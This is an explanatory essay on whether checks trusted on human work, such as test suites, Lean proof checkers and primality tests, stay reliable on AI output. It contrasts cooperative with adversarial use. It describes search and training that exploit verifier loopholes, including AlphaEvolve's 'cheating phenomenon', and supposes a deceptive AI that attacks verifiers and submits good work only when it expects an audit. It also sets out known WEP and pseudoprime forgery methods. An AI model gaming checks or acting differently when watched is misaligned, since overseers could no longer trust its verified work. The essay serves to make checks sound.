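# Is a verifier that works on human work safe to use on AI output? Cooperative and adversarial use of checks

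## What a verifier is and what testing it on human work shows

A verifier, or check, is any procedure that takes a piece of work and accepts it, rejects it or gives it a score. Programmers run test suites on changes to their software, mathematicians can use a program to check every step of a proof, and university examiners mark students' work. Most of these checks were developed for human work and are trusted because of how well they performed on it. AI systems now write a growing share of software and mathematics, and their users mostly apply the checks they already had. Those checks may not be as reliable on AI output. This concern is separate from the more familiar question of whether an AI system that passes a human exam has the skills the exam is meant to test.

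Most of the AI systems in question are language models. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how likely each fragment is to follow the text before it. It writes by picking each next fragment at random according to those probabilities, so it will often give different answers to the same problem. Users can exploit this with a simple kind of search called best-of-n, in which they have the model produce n candidates and keep the one that a verifier scores highest.

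In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem several times, each attempt earns a reward, and training changes the model itself so that attempts like the better-rewarded ones become more likely. When the reward is an automatic verifier's verdict, developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes it as one of the main ways of making language models reason better.

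### Verdicts and errors

A verifier makes a mistake when its verdict differs from the ground truth, which is whether the work is actually correct. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, write a verifier as a function V that takes a problem x and an answer y and returns 1 to accept the answer or 0 to reject it. They also define V*, a hypothetical perfect verifier that always returns the true verdict. V* is usually too expensive to run or impossible to build, so people use V instead. Comparing the verdicts of V and V* gives four possible outcomes.

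| | The work is correct | The work is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The verifier accepts** | True positive | False positive |
| **The verifier rejects** | False negative | True negative |

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong work that the verifier accepts. The false-negative rate is the share of correct work that it rejects. A verifier can do well on one and badly on the other. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, where a rule-based answer checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers but accepted no wrong ones. Such checkers tend to reject correct answers written in different notation from the answer key, such as "0.5" instead of "1/2". A language model in the same role rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. False positives matter more for safety, since accepted work goes into use and may not be checked again.

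A unit test is a short program that runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A test of a sorting function might run it on the list 3, 1, 2 and check that the result is 1, 2, 3. A function that sorts correctly but drops repeated entries will pass this test. If no other test uses a list with repeated entries, the function will pass the whole suite, which is a false positive.

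A proof checker, such as the widely used Lean, works on proofs written in a formal language. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that a carefully written piece of code, called the kernel, compares each step with the axioms and rules of a logical system, and that the rest of the software does not have to be trusted because the kernel will reject any faulty proof it produces. Examiners, by contrast, rely on a mark scheme and their own knowledge, and they may pass a fluent answer with a gap in it or fail a correct one that uses an unfamiliar method.

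All of these check work against a specification, a precise statement of what the work must satisfy, which may differ from what the user wants. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that for n greater than 2 no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. The informal statement assumes that natural numbers start at 1. If the formal version includes zero, then 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ is a solution, and a proof checker will certify a proof that the theorem is false. The checker has made no error with respect to the formal statement, but it has accepted wrong work if the ground truth is the theorem Fermat meant. An error rate therefore means little until someone says which ground truth it refers to. Gupta and Joshi point out that this is a choice, since a right answer that rests on faulty reasoning is a false positive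 if the reasoning was supposed to count.

### What the record measures

Suppose 1,000 people each submit a program, and a slow, thorough review finds that 800 programs are right and 200 are wrong. The verifier accepts 792 of the right programs and 4 of the wrong ones, so its false-negative rate is 1% (8 out of 800) and its false-positive rate is 2% (4 out of 200). It is correct on 988 of the 1,000 programs, and only 0.5% of the 796 it accepts are wrong.

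The 2% rate was measured only on those 200 human mistakes. If they are a random sample of the mistakes that such people make on such tasks, a standard 95% interval for the rate runs from about 0.8% to 5%. But the interval accounts only for sampling error within that one source of mistakes, so it doesn't cover mistakes from a source that nobody sampled.

### The argument for reuse

The case for using the same check on AI output is a serious one. In its strongest form it goes like this:

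1. The verifier has been right on nearly all the human work that anyone has tried it on.
2. It judges the work, and not the author.
3. So it will be right on nearly all AI work.

Large open-source organisations have made it a rule to judge code by the same standards whether or not AI helped write it. The OpenInfra Foundation, which hosts software projects for data centres, states in its AI policy, revised in September 2026, that "neither a higher nor a lower bar applies because a tool was involved". The Linux Foundation likewise asks reviewers to treat AI-generated code no differently in its *Guidance Regarding Use of Generative AI Tools for Open Source Software Development*. Neither body relies on automatic tests alone. OpenInfra also requires an accountable human who understands the contribution, and warns contributors not to trust AI output implicitly.

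Proof checkers give the claim its best support. Chow, Liao and Qin (2026), in *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem*, used language-model agents to help build a formal proof of a 1982 theorem in geometry. The release has 1,945,081 lines, which no human will read in full. They note that Lean's kernel applies the same rules to a proof whether a person, an agent, or both together wrote it. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) similarly argues that knowing where an informal proof came from is no substitute for examining it. An earlier survey, cited by Gupta and Joshi, goes further and presents training on verifiable rewards as all but immune to cheating, because a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

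### Why the conclusion does not follow

A verifier that ignores who wrote a submission can still be less accurate on AI output than on human work. A test suite returns the same result for a given program whether it is submitted under a person's name or a model's. But its error rate over many programs depends on which programs are submitted, so the same test suite can have different error rates for different sources of submissions.

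A little arithmetic makes this plain. Sort the wrong submissions by kind of mistake. Let wₖ be the share of mistakes of kind k, and aₖ the share of that kind which the verifier accepts. Then

false-positive rate = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

Roughly speaking, the verifier determines the aₖ and the source of submissions determines the wₖ. Suppose 190 of the 200 human mistakes show up on ordinary inputs, where the tests catch every one, and 10 show up only on rare inputs, where the tests miss 4. The overall miss rate is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.4, which is the 2% from before. For a model whose mistakes split evenly between the two kinds, the same tests would have a miss rate of 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. For a model whose mistakes all showed up on ordinary inputs, the rate would be zero. If no human in the sample made a particular kind of mistake, its aₖ is unknown.

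Even if a verifier's error rates stay the same, a larger share of the work it accepts will be wrong when more of the work it checks is wrong. If a model gets only 200 of 1,000 programs right, a verifier with the old rates accepts 198 right programs and 16 wrong ones, so 7.5% of the accepted programs are wrong, up from 0.5%.

Medicine has known a version of this problem, called the spectrum effect, since the 1970s. Diagnostic tests go wrong mostly on borderline cases, and a study that compares the plainly ill with the plainly healthy contains few of those. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) imagine a family doctor who is considering a new test for bacterial infection. In a study of 40 infected hospital patients and 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic, the test detects 97% of infections and correctly clears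 97% of the uninfected. In a study of the general population, those figures are 72% and 92%. If one in ten of the doctor's patients has an infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection according to the first study and a 50% chance according to the second. These numbers are hypothetical, but *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* presents evidence of the effect from real biopsies, in the diagnosis of the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. A change of population is enough to make a test less accurate, even though patients are not trying to fool it.

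The same thing happens when language models check each other's work. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models each judge solutions by all 15, on problems with known answers, 2,347 of them in mathematics. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the answer key. To keep the comparison fair, they measured error detection only on problems where every model had produced at least one wrong solution. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from a fairly weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from a stronger one, Qwen3-32B. Its false-positive rate was therefore 32% for the weaker model's solutions and 83% for the stronger model's. Weak models contradict themselves and make other obvious errors, whereas a strong model that misses a case early on tends to reason consistently from there to a wrong answer. The pattern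 held for nearly all the verifiers, and also in tests of general knowledge and verbal reasoning.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, all the authors in the experiment were machines, and a language model is probably easier to fool than a test suite. The figures therefore don't directly measure what happens when a verifier moves from human to AI work. They do refute the idea that a verifier has the same error rate for every author. Hiding the author's name does not help either. In the medical image experiment reported in *Verification Mirage* (2026), every answer was wrong, and the verifying models did not know which model had written it. They still accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors.

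Submissions to a check can change in at least three ways when they come from AI instead of people. A model can make different mistakes from the people whose work was used to test the check. A user can generate many attempts with the model and keep one that passes, which makes a false positive more likely even if the check rarely produces one on a single attempt. A developer can train the model on the check's verdicts, which may teach it to make the errors that the check misses.

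There is good evidence that humans and AI models make different mistakes, at least in code. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) collected 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C, and had three families of models write each function from its description. The AI versions were about half as long, and Improta and colleagues attribute much of the difference to omissions such as missing error handling, edge cases and input validation. Automatic analysis found defects typical of old, much-revised software in the human code, and simpler, more repetitive defects, such as unused parameters, in the AI code. The AI code did worse on security in Python and Java, but in C the human code had more of the severe security findings.

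Most of the models in the study are old. A newer one, Claude Opus 4.8, still produced defects on about two thirds of 600 tasks, but Improta and colleagues had picked those tasks from the most trouble-prone in their collection, so the result does not estimate its ordinary performance. They showed that the wₖ in the formula differ, but they did not measure how many wrong programs any test suite lets through, so the aₖ remain unknown. They worry that people calibrated today's review habits and tools on human code and may be using them to look for the wrong defects.

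Mathematicians report something similar about reading proofs. Klowden and Tao write that experienced readers form a first impression from the "smell" of an argument. This works tolerably well with human authors, because a lack of the right intuition usually shows in how they write. AI-written mathematics can look flawless and yet assert that all odd numbers are prime, a mistake that human mathematicians are trained out of early. Models have become much better at mathematics since Klowden and Tao wrote this in March 2026, but their point about appearances doesn't depend on how often such mistakes occur. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted in *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025), attributes the problem to the author's aim. He says a human author believes the paper is true, while the standard for a language model's output is plausibility.

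Published error rates are even less of a guide when a model makes repeated attempts or is trained on a verifier's verdicts. Gupta and Joshi found that almost all of these rates were measured on a fixed set of outputs, whereas a model in training keeps changing what it submits. Once a check's verdicts select or shape the work, its use is adversarial, even if no one means to deceive. A low error rate at the start is then little assurance, since Egashira and colleagues saw training collapse under a verifier that had at first accepted very few wrong answers.

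## Cooperative and adversarial use of a check

An average error rate is informative only if the work does not depend on where the verifier goes wrong. In cooperative use, submissions come from a source that takes no account of the verifier's errors, such as programmers who are trying to write correct code. Let D be the distribution of work from that source, and let V and V* be the actual and the perfect verifier, as before. The false-positive rate is

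Pr[V(x, y) = 1 | V*(x, y) = 0], with y drawn from D.

The vertical bar means "given that". An estimate from a random sample holds for later submissions as long as D stays the same.

In adversarial use, the choice of submission depends on what the verifier accepts. The submitter may be a person, a search program or a training process. Let R be the set of all submissions that this submitter is able to produce. The number that counts is now

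max Pr[V(x, y) = 1], over all y in R with V*(x, y) = 0,

which is the chance that the verifier accepts the most misleading wrong submission within reach. The probability refers only to the verifier's own random choices, such as a secret key. A test suite usually makes none, so its worst case is either 0 or 1. Suppose there are a million equally likely wrong programs and the tests miss one of them. The average error is one in a million, and the worst case is 1.

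An average cannot exceed a maximum, so the worst case limits the risk from every submitter confined to R. If it is zero, no amount of searching within R will get wrong work accepted. If it is 1, a submitter may still not find the bad program, and someone who tries ten programs at random almost certainly won't. The risk from a real optimiser lies between the average and the worst case, and tends to rise with optimisation pressure. As the pressure rises, the shares wₖ in the earlier formula shift towards the kinds of mistake that the verifier tends to accept. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once it is a target.

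The use of a verifier is cooperative if the submitter would keep making the same mistakes even if the verifier started accepting a different set of wrong answers. It is adversarial if the submitter's mistakes would change to match the wrong answers the verifier now accepts.

### Noise and forgery

Engineers have long dealt with this distinction in checksums. A checksum is a short value that a sender computes from a message and transmits with it, so that the receiver can repeat the computation and compare the results. Koopman, Driscoll and Hall (2015) explain in *Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms*, a study for the US aviation regulator, that essentially random data will match a k-bit check by chance with probability 1/2ᵏ, or about one in 4.3 billion for 32 bits. Cyclic redundancy codes (CRCs), a common type of check, also catch every error that flips fewer than some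 fixed number of bits. Electrical noise is about as cooperative as a source of errors can be, because it does not depend on the checksum.

A forger can defeat the same check every time, because someone who alters data in transit can also alter the checksum to match (Shirey, 2007, *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*). *Intercepting Mobile Communications* (Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner, 2001) showed that this was still possible in WEP, an early security protocol for Wi-Fi, even though WEP encrypted the message and its checksum together.

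WEP combined the message M and its checksum c(M) with a secret stream of bits S by an operation called XOR, written ⊕, which flips a bit wherever the other string has a 1. The transmitted text was therefore C = S ⊕ (M, c(M)). The attack relies on a property of the checksum, which is that c(M ⊕ Δ) = c(M) ⊕ c(Δ). An attacker who wants to flip certain bits of the message writes a string Δ with a 1 in each of those places, and sends on

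C ⊕ (Δ, c(Δ)) = S ⊕ (M ⊕ Δ, c(M ⊕ Δ)).

The receiver decrypts this to an altered message with a valid checksum. The attacker needs neither the key nor the original message. The check misses random corruption only once in 4.3 billion times, but it never detects this forgery.

A more complicated checksum would not have been enough, since anyone who knows a message can compute any public function of it. Borisov and colleagues concluded that WEP needed a keyed message authentication code, a value that depends on a secret key as well as the message. Without the key, a forger can do little better than guess, so even the best forgery is very unlikely to be accepted. A check is sound if it gives this kind of guarantee no matter who submits the work.

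### What the submitter can reach

The worst case depends on R, and designers often underestimate what belongs in it. Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995) describes how one of Britain's largest banks let its cash machines work while its main computer was busy overnight. The bank wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, and the machine checked it against the PIN the customer typed. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine put someone else's account number on his own card, typed his own PIN and withdrew the victim's money. The check was adequate for cards as the bank had issued them, but the encoding machine let criminals use altered ones.

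Designers who deliberately assume a powerful adversary can still miss an attack. In 1978 Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol by which two computers could confirm each other's identity over a network. They assumed that an intruder could intercept, alter and replay any message, an extreme view that they called "the only safe one". Seventeen years later Gavin Lowe found an attack. Alice opens a conversation with Charlie, a legitimate but dishonest user, and Charlie relays her messages to Bob so that Bob takes him for Alice. Paulson (2022) explains in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* that Needham and Schroeder had assumed an intruder who controlled the network but was not one of its legitimate users.

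This history also suggests why testing on a sample is such weak evidence about the worst case. If a check rejects all of 10,000 randomly sampled wrong answers, its average error rate is probably below 0.03%. Its error rate on a particular wrong answer may still be 100%, because the sample need not contain that answer. Anderson and Needham contrast Murphy's computer, where things go wrong by accident, with Satan's, which gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment. Random testing suits Murphy's computer because it finds common faults quickly and misses mainly rare ones, but an opponent can make a rare fault common by triggering it deliberately.

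### Honest and malicious proofs

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* draws a similar line. It calls a proof attempt honest when "the goal is to create a valid proof". An honest attempt may contain mistakes and faulty code, but not code that clearly serves only to get around the system. It calls code malicious if it "goes out of its way to trick or mislead the user", exploits bugs or compromises the system. It classifies unreviewed AI-generated proofs and programs as malicious.

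Both definitions refer to aims, which nobody can determine from an unreviewed proof. The rule for AI makes most sense as a precaution. Until someone has reviewed a proof, users should allow for the possibility that search or training has found a loophole. It is less clear which checks this precaution requires. The developers recommend the strictest of their graded checks whenever a proof may be malicious, but they also write that it should be necessary only in high-risk settings, such as competitions with large rewards or work by unaligned AI. An unreviewed AI proof in a hobby project seems to need the strictest check under the first recommendation but not under the second.

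Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, has a tool called *verify_proof* that checks whether a candidate proof establishes a formal statement. To handle large volumes, the tool relies on the Lean environment to behave correctly. The documentation calls this "usually fine" but warns that "a sufficiently creative adversary" can make invalid proofs appear valid, because a Lean file may contain programs that run while Lean processes it. The company does not expect to remove this limitation and refers users with untrusted code to slower tools that run the proof in isolation.

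The tool has another gap that matters little in cooperative use. Some problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, such as "find all x with property P". Axiom Math does not check the form of the answer, and notes that trivial answers are easy to find. A submission could answer "the set of all x with property P" and include a valid proof that this is correct. A mathematician trying to solve the problem would not bother to submit that, but a search for anything that passes might well produce it.

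### Hard cases

Drilling a student on the mark scheme is a mild case of adversarial use. If examiners give a mark for the phrase "down the concentration gradient", the student learns to write it, with or without understanding diffusion, and would have learned a different phrase if the scheme had rewarded that instead. The student breaks no rule, and much of what the drill teaches is probably correct. But the examiners can no longer assume that the phrase indicates understanding as reliably as it did among students who had never seen the scheme.

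Nearly all programmers revise their code and rerun the test suite until it passes, which is harder to classify as cooperative or adversarial. Their finished code depends on the tests, because the bugs that survive are the ones the tests miss. A programmer who reads each failure, finds the cause and fixes it is still not adding bugs in the places the tests don't check. This is close to cooperative use, and error rates measured on finished human code already include its effect. But a programmer who changes lines at random until the failures stop is searching for anything the tests accept.

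Suppose an amateur sends a thousand mistaken proofs of a famous conjecture to a referee who accepts 2% of wrong proofs. If the amateur writes them all before seeing any verdict, the 2% rate still applies to each proof, and the referee will accept about 20. If the amateur then shows a colleague one accepted proof without mentioning the other 999 submissions, the colleague may think that a wrong proof had only a 2% chance of being accepted, when it was almost certain that the referee would accept at least one. The colleague sees this proof because the referee wrongly accepted it, so for the colleague the check was in adversarial use, even if the amateur is sincere.

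Evolutionary search selects candidates by their scores and has no intent, sincere or otherwise. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, keeps a population of programs. A language model writes variations on the better ones, an evaluator scores them, and the high-scoring programs become the basis for the next round. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) expresses the aim of such a search as p* = arg max V(p), the program with the highest score among all possible programs. The formula includes the evaluator's score V but not the ground truth V*.

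Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on it in several, so adversarial use of a well-built check can produce very good work. But the team also observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited loopholes in the set-up instead of finding real solutions. Some loopholes arose because an evaluator tested a condition only at selected points when it had to hold everywhere.

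Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function −sin²(10πx) passes because it equals zero at all eleven points, but it is negative everywhere else in the interval. A mathematician would hardly ever submit such a function by accident, but a search may drift towards one if negative values improve its score.

Checking an honest AI's work is a cooperative use, even if its mistakes look unlike human ones, provided that the AI makes only one attempt and was not trained on the verdicts of this check or a similar one. Its mistakes then do not depend on where the verifier errs. The error rate measured on human work may be badly wrong for the AI's work, but a new sample of the AI's work would give a usable rate. Many current models do not meet the training condition because they learned from automatic verdicts. Even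 a single answer from one of them may be the product of a long selection during training.

An AI that means to deceive is the actual worst case. It could search for rare errors in the verifier and attack the software around it. It could also submit good work whenever it expected an audit, so even an error rate measured on its past output would not predict how often the verifier errs on the submissions that matter. Its ability to exploit the verifier still depends on R. If it cannot learn or guess where the verifier errs, it can only get bad work accepted by luck.

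### Distribution shift and overfitting

Adversarial use is easy to confuse with two other problems. The first is distribution shift, a change in the source of submissions that does not respond to the verifier's errors. Examples include the honest AI with unfamiliar mistakes and the medical tests that do worse in a new population. Checksums are affected too. Koopman and colleagues assume that bit errors are random and independent, and warn that their results may not apply where a hardware fault produces errors in a pattern. The remedy for distribution shift is to measure the verifier again on the new source, but under adversarial use the new measurement can go out of date as soon as the submitter adapts.

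A common result of adversarial use is overfitting, where the work fits the particular examples in a check instead of the general rule behind them. Fresh examples expose overfitting. The function −sin²(10πx) would fail at once if the evaluator chose its eleven points at random for each test. But fresh examples do not help when every version of the check shares the same error. If a company's programmers never think of testing a sorting function on repeated entries, a second test suite from the same team will miss the same bug as the first. A search that has found such a gap in the tests will do just as well on the new ones.

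### Whether "adversarial" implies intent

An adversary usually means someone who wants to win, so it may seem unfair to use the word for a diligent student and confused to use it for a search program. Developers could also take the word to mean that they have nothing to worry about until a model shows signs of bad intentions.

Selection can defeat a check without anyone intending it. Farmers in India began to grow a purple-leaved variety of rice so that they could recognise and pull up the green wild rice that grew among it as a weed. *Interspecific Hybridization Is an Important Driving Force for Origin and Diversification* reports that within 20 years the gene for purple leaves had spread so far among the weeds that farmers could no longer rely on colour to identify them. Leaf colour presumably worked well as a check in the first season, but the weeds acquired the gene by crossing with the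 crop, and weeding by colour favoured the plants that had it. *Population Genomic Approaches for Weed Science* gives other cases, including a barnyard grass that came to look like rice because people weeded by hand.

The objection is correct that intent makes a practical difference. A deceiver can hide what it has found and respond to countermeasures, while AlphaEvolve's loopholes were visible in its output to anyone who looked. Intent also matters for blame. But a user who wants to know whether a measured error rate still applies only needs to ask whether anything selected the work using the check's verdicts.

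### The cost of suspicion

Treating every submission as hostile would take a lot of resources, and security engineers do not generally recommend it. Bellovin (2003), in *Security Mechanisms for the Internet*, advises that a website with only public information may not merit much protection, while a major backbone router needs very strong mechanisms. Anderson and Needham concede that one of their own protocol repairs might be "overkill in some applications". Another drawback is that strict checks may reject more correct work.

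A user can avoid much of the computing time by applying a fast check during a search and a strict one only to the result. If a search produces 10,000 candidates, and the fast check takes 0.2 seconds and the strict one ten minutes, strictly checking every candidate would take 69 days. Running the fast check on all of them and the strict check on the winner takes about 43 minutes. This works less well if the winner fails and the user goes back for another candidate, because the user is then selecting for candidates that pass the strict check too. After enough repeats, the strict check is in adversarial use, like the fast one.

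Cooperative assumptions are reasonable when the author is trying to be correct, nobody has used the check to choose among many attempts or to train the author, and the check's error rate was measured on similar work. A mathematician checking their own proof in Lean meets these conditions, as does an engineer protecting a cable inside a sealed machine against noise. It also helps if mistakes are easy to find and undo, because a wrong assumption then does little harm.

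AI output can also meet these conditions. A developer can keep one check out of training and search and run it once on the final result. That check has a meaningful average error rate, but the developer should measure it on wrong work that has already passed the earlier checks, because those mistakes are likely to be harder to spot than the ones in a first draft.

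## Checks that hold whoever submits the work

For some checks, there is a proof that they will hardly ever accept wrong work, no matter who submits it or how long the submitter searches. Forged checksums and searches that exploit loopholes therefore don't show that every check fails under enough optimisation. Tests for prime numbers show where such a guarantee comes from and how easily programmers can lose it.

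A prime is a whole number greater than 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself. Every other whole number greater than 1 is composite. Encryption software uses primes with hundreds of digits, and nobody could try every possible divisor of a number that size. Programmers therefore use quicker tests, which can occasionally accept a composite.

### The Miller–Rabin test

The most widely used of these tests, Miller–Rabin, works with remainders after division by n, the number being tested. It relies on two facts about primes. If n is prime and does not divide the whole number a, then aⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1. If n is prime and the square of a whole number leaves remainder 1, then the number itself leaves remainder 1 or n − 1. Mathematicians write the remainder n − 1 as −1, because adding 1 to it gives a multiple of n.

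The lecture notes MIT's *Primality proving* (2025) give the procedure for an odd number n:

1. Write n − 1 as 2ˢ × t, where t is odd.
2. Pick a whole number a from 1 to n − 1, called the base.
3. Compute the remainder of aᵗ. If it is 1 or −1, accept n.
4. Otherwise square the remainder, up to s − 1 times. If −1 appears, accept n.
5. If −1 never appears, reject n, which is certainly composite.

Squaring aᵗ a total of s times gives aⁿ⁻¹, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by n if n is prime. In that case, the remainder just before the first 1 must be −1, unless the sequence started at 1. A prime therefore always passes, and a composite passes only if its remainders follow the same pattern.

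For example, 561 is 3 × 11 × 17. Since 560 = 2⁴ × 35, the test with base 2 starts from 2³⁵, which leaves remainder 263 when divided by 561. Squaring gives 166, then 67, and one more squaring would give 1. But 67 is neither 1 nor −1, so 561 cannot be prime. An older test that checks only whether the final remainder is 1 would have accepted 561.

The composite number 2047 = 23 × 89 passes the test with base 2. Since 2046 = 2 × 1023, s is 1 and the test only computes the remainder of 2¹⁰²³ when divided by 2047. The power 2¹¹ = 2048 leaves remainder 1. Since 1023 = 11 × 93, 2¹⁰²³ is (2¹¹)⁹³, which leaves remainder 1⁹³ = 1, so the test accepts 2047. With base 3 the remainder is 1565, and the test rejects it. The number passes with 242 of the 2,046 possible bases, or about 12%.

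Michael Rabin and Louis Monier independently proved that, for any odd composite number, at least three quarters of the possible bases in the Miller-Rabin test show that it is composite. This holds even for a number that an adversary has designed.

### Random numbers and constructed numbers

Very few composites pass with base 2. In *The Pseudoprimes to 25·10⁹*, Pomerance, Selfridge and Wagstaff (1980) found only 4,842 among the some 11.4 billion odd composites below 25 billion, or about one in 2.4 million. The test is even more reliable for large random numbers. If a random odd number of 4,096 bits passes once with a random base, the chance that it is composite is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, by a bound in the MIT notes.

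Software that generates its own primes by testing random numbers can rely on such averages, but in some applications someone else supplies the number. In Diffie–Hellman key exchange, two computers use a large prime, which one of them may supply, to agree on a secret over a public channel. If the supposed prime is a suitable composite, an eavesdropper can work out the secret. *Prime and Prejudice* (Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues, 2018) cites socat, a tool popular with security professionals, whose developers discovered that a 1,024-bit "prime" in its code was composite. They did not know how it had been chosen and could not rule out a deliberate trapdoor.

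A composite that passes for several known bases needs prime factors that behave alike. The 1980 search found exactly one number below 25 billion that passes for all of 2, 3, 5 and 7:

3,215,031,751 = 151 × 751 × 28,351.

Call this number n. Half of n − 1 is odd, so for each base a, the test uses only the remainder of a to the power (n − 1)/2 on division by n. For bases 2 and 5, this power leaves remainder 1 on division by each of the three factors, and for bases 3 and 7 it leaves −1. Because the three remainders match for each of these bases, division by n leaves the same remainder, and the test accepts n. Base 11 gives 1 for the factor 151 but −1 for 751, so the test rejects n.

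François Arnault found a way to produce this agreement on purpose. The method takes a list of bases and works out which remainders the smallest factor must leave so that the factors agree on every base. It combines these conditions into one, then searches for a prime that meets it and also makes the other factors prime. A longer list only adds conditions of the same kind, and Albrecht and colleagues point out that the method can handle every prime below 1,000 as a base. An adversary can therefore build a composite that passes for all of these bases, even though such composites are extremely rare among random numbers.

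### What happened in real software

Albrecht and colleagues examined the primality tests in a range of cryptographic libraries, the shared code that other programs use for encryption. They constructed composite numbers to exploit each library's weaknesses and reported the results to the developers.

| Library | How it chose bases | Chance that the best constructed composite passed | Developers' response |
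|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | At random, but only two for numbers of 1,300 bits or more | 1 in 16 | Kept the defaults in 2018, then adopted a new test for version 3.0 |
| GNU GMP | By a rule that depended only on the number under test | Certain, with up to 15 bases | No change |
| Cryptlib | From a fixed list of primes | Certain | No change |
| JavaScript Big Number | From a fixed list of primes | Certain | No reply |
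| LibTomCrypt | From a fixed list of primes | Certain | Planned to switch to a different test |
| WolfSSL | From a fixed list of primes | Certain | Switched to pseudorandom bases and used more of them |

OpenSSL's documentation stated an error rate below 2⁻⁸⁰, which was correct for random numbers. Larger random numbers need fewer bases to reach that rate, so OpenSSL used only two for the largest. Researchers submitted numbers of the form (2x + 1)(4x + 1), where x is odd and both factors are prime. These numbers pass the test for nearly a quarter of all bases, the most that the theorem allows. For example, 703 = 19 × 37 passes for 162 of its 702 bases. With two random bases, a large number of this form passes about one time in 16. An attacker whose numbers are silently rejected can keep submitting them until one passes.

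GMP's bases looked random, but the generator started from the same state every time, so anyone could calculate which bases it would use for a given number. The researchers built a 1,024-bit composite that always passed with 15 bases, the minimum the documentation recommended.

These failures did not compromise every application. OpenSSL's own Diffie–Hellman code also requires (p − 1)/2 to be prime, where p is the supplied prime, and the researchers could not build a composite that met both conditions. Two other libraries, Bouncy Castle and Botan, allowed more choice of parameters, and the researchers constructed malicious ones that passed.

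### How randomness repairs the test

The repair is to draw enough bases at random from the whole possible range after the number has arrived. A fixed composite passes the test for each base with probability at most 1/4, and the draws are independent, so it passes for all k bases with probability at most 4⁻ᵏ. This holds even if the submitter knows everything about the test except which bases will be drawn. With 40 bases, the bound is 2⁻⁸⁰, the worst-case error that OpenSSL had promised.

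Repeated attempts weaken this guarantee very slowly. Suppose a submitter makes N attempts, and the verifier draws k fresh bases each time. Whatever the submitter has learned from earlier verdicts, the next composite still passes with probability at most 4⁻ᵏ. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

Pr[at least one composite passes] ≤ N × 4⁻ᵏ.

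A billion attempts is about 2³⁰, so to keep the chance of any error below 2⁻⁴⁰, the verifier needs 4ᵏ to be at least about 2⁷⁰, which means 35 bases. If the submitter makes a thousand times as many attempts, the verifier needs only five more bases, which increases its work by a seventh.

This works only if the verifier draws new bases for each check. If it drew 15 secret bases once and reused them for every check, a submitter who kept trying suitable composites could expect one to pass after roughly a billion attempts, and that composite would then pass every time.

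Massimo and Paterson (2020), in *A Performant, Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing*, designed a replacement that gives the right answer with probability at least 1 − 2⁻¹²⁸ on every input. It was 17% faster than OpenSSL's default test on random 1,024-bit odd numbers, and OpenSSL's developers adopted their suggestions in full. Protecting against the worst case need not slow ordinary use much, because most random numbers are composite and fail on the first base.

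A fixed rule can also be sound if it covers enough bases. PrimePages' *Miller's test* states that n is prime if it passes for every whole-number base a greater than 1 and below 2(log n)², provided that the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true. This hypothesis concerns functions that describe how primes are distributed. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the version this rule needs with the company's AI model Claude. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed the result with computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The rule therefore no longer depends on an unproved assumption, but it requires about four million bases for a 2,048-bit number, while a few dozen randomly chosen bases give almost the same assurance.

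Albrecht and colleagues recommend the Baillie–PSW test, which combines Miller–Rabin in base 2 with a different kind of test. Nobody has found a composite that passes both parts, and none exists below 2⁶⁴. But nobody has proved that larger ones don't exist, and Carl Pomerance has argued informally that infinitely many do. Skilled people's failure to break Baillie–PSW is much better evidence for it than a sample of random numbers, but a more capable searcher could still find a composite that passes.

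### Soundness against every prover

Computer scientists have extended this kind of guarantee far beyond prime numbers. In an interactive proof, a program called the prover tries to convince another program, the verifier, that a statement is true. They exchange messages, and the verifier makes random choices along the way. A good protocol has two properties:

- Completeness: if the statement is true, the verifier accepts an honest prover with probability 1, or very close to it.
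- Soundness: if the statement is false, the verifier accepts with probability at most ε, whatever the prover does.

The number ε is a small error bound fixed by the design. Completeness concerns only a prover that follows the rules, since a prover can always fail on purpose. Soundness covers every possible prover, including one with far more computing power than the verifier. In the earlier worst-case formula, the set R of reachable submissions now contains every possible submission, and the maximum is still at most ε. Miller–Rabin with k random bases is a very simple case in which the prover sends a number and claims it is prime. The test has perfect completeness, and its ε is 4⁻ᵏ.

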